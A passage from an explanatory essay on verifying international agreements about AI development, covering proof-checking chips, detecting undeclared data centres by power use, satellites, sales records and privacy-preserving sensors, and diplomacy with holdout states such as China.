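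The rest of the chip is harder to share, since a hidden circuit could let code bypass both checkers. Baker and colleagues want researchers to develop open, heavily vetted designs for the circuits that start a chip securely and protect it from tampering. Somebody would first have to work out how to compare a detailed scan of a finished chip with its published design, which they list as an unsolved problem. Until then, rivals could put more trust in separate devices they had inspected together. Engineers could attach some of these to existing chips.

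Joint production would help with the parts that inspectors cannot verify afterwards. For flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie propose putting staff from each bloc in the factory and processors from rival countries inside one device. Both measures would also suit a proof checker. The countries would not need to share their most advanced technology if the checker were made with an older manufacturing process that each had mastered.

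States may find it hardest to agree on who controls changes to the rules. Few governments would let a rival tighten the rules on their own military computers, so states would probably insist on a veto, even though it could delay urgent repairs. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Full coverage would have to include military and intelligence computers, even if the checker were perfectly fair. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between openness and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, because states think that revealing enough to show compliance makes them less safe. They consider agreements to pool resources much easier, and say states could verify many of these today. Their precedent is the European Coal and Steel Community, in which countries that had recently fought each other placed important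 industries under common institutions. States could jointly build a laboratory for proof-checking chips in the same way, long before anyone agreed to install the chips everywhere.

### How a hidden site might come to light

Once every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, inspectors mainly have to find undeclared old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search will be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous systems need fewer chips.

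Electricity use is the most obvious clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The power figures below use the same rate per chip for smaller sites. The judgements about detection combine Koopmanschap and Barten's with those Scher and colleagues made for MIRI's draft treaty.

| H100s at the site | Power | Prospects of finding it |
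|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Good, unless the state takes unusual trouble to hide it |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Probably good, since satellites work reliably above about 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Uncertain |
| 100 | 130 kW | Poor |
| 16 | 21 kW | Very poor, since a few home car chargers draw as much |

More efficient chips make hiding easier. If a new chip did twice as much computing per watt as an H100, a site just below 10 megawatts could do the work of more than 15,000 H100s.

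A government could also hide a large site's power supply. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate power in the low hundreds of megawatts, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers secret generation on this scale possible. The site would still give off heat, and its builders would need equipment, fuel and staff.

A state might also hide AI training under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train AI there on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is maintenance. At the rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 unexpected interruptions a day. Many would need only a restart, but even a few repairs a day would be very difficult on the seabed. Underwater microphones and robot submarines could help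 inspectors find such a site, especially if states agreed to let each other deploy them in suitable waters.

Sales records help investigators trace chips that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to particular companies. The other 4.5 million included about 1.1 million attributed to China as a whole. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the world's chips, though it did not look for smaller sites. Investigators who know who bought a chip have someone to question, but they may still not know which building it is in.

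Spies, defectors and whistleblowers can reveal a site that leaves few physical traces. They are most useful against big projects, which employ many people who might talk. A site with a few hundred chips might need only a handful of trusted staff.

Omohundro's idea of sensors with provable limits could extend the search into places where states would never admit foreign cameras. Suppose a foreign inspector installs an electricity meter at a military base. Its program may send an alarm if the load looks like an AI data centre, and otherwise must send the same routine message every day. Let x and y be any two possible power records, let A(x) be 1 if x meets the alarm condition and 0 if it does not, and let M(x) be the message sent. The privacy rule is then:

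if A(x) = A(y) = 0, then M(x) = M(y).

Both states could check a proof that the program obeys this rule for every pair of records. As long as no alarm sounded, the inspectors would learn nothing about the base except that its load had not met the condition. A second proof could show that the alarm always sounds when it should.

The meter would still need trustworthy hardware, and the host could run a hidden power line around it. False alarms would also be a burden. If inspectors monitored a million buildings and one in a thousand set off an alarm for harmless reasons, they would have a thousand sites to visit.

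### Talks so far

In July 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior staff at leading AI companies called on the American government to support international work on tools that could "deliberately pace" the development of the most advanced AI. They wanted society to have the option of taking more time to improve security and oversight. Democracy Now! reported that Trump, asked about calls for regulation, said he was looking at controls but did not want restrictions to leave the United States second to China.

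Tegmark was more hopeful about a deal with China. In the same broadcast, he compared the situation to the Cold War, when Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev made deals about nuclear weapons despite trusting each other little. A shared fear can produce agreements between enemies, but the Cold War agreements mostly limited missiles and launchers that satellites could count, while thousands of AI chips can sit in an ordinary building. Harack and colleagues add that new ways to verify missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. This is a reason to fund verification research now, even if no agreement is close.

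Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in September 2026 while Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of an agreement on common rules for AI hardware. The signatories had in any case asked for much less than the 2023 plan, since a tool for slowing AI down could work at large sites without a proof checker in every powerful computer.

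### If a capable state stays out

Some states would stay out because they could not afford to join. Smallpox is a good precedent, since Barrett found that eradicating it depended on richer countries helping those that lacked the means to eliminate it. Replacing a million H100-equivalents would cost about $11 billion at the price estimated for the end of 2026, which rich governments could easily pay. Money would be much less persuasive to a great power that expected unrestricted AI to give it an advantage.

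The other states could write an agreement that takes effect only when every capable state has ratified it. This protects them from complying alone, the worst result in the payoff table, but it gives every capable state a veto. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has such a clause, which requires 44 listed countries to ratify it, and it was still not in force three decades after it opened for signature.

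The coalition could instead go ahead without the holdout and rely on its lead. If China stayed out with a tenth of the world's computing power and multiplied it by 2.5 each year, it would take about two and a half years to reach the present world total. The coalition could use that time to develop checkers and defences. But China could still run a dangerous system that needed only a small part of the computing power it already had, and coalition members might soon drop restrictions that put them at a disadvantage.

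A coalition might also threaten to sabotage or bomb an undeclared site. The threat might deter a weak state from cheating, but a state with nuclear weapons might not believe it, because attacking such a state could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Offering benefits is safer and could be combined with an embargo. States that accepted the checker could receive advanced chips, servicing for their factories and a share of the medicines and other discoveries that verified AI produced. This would work best on a government that wanted AI mainly for economic growth. To make China this offer, the United States would have to sell it some of the hardware that the December bills would ban.

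If none of this persuades the holdout, its neighbours can still put verified guards on their own power grids, weapons and DNA synthesizers without anyone else's consent. But a virus made on an unguarded synthesizer in the holdout state could still reach them.
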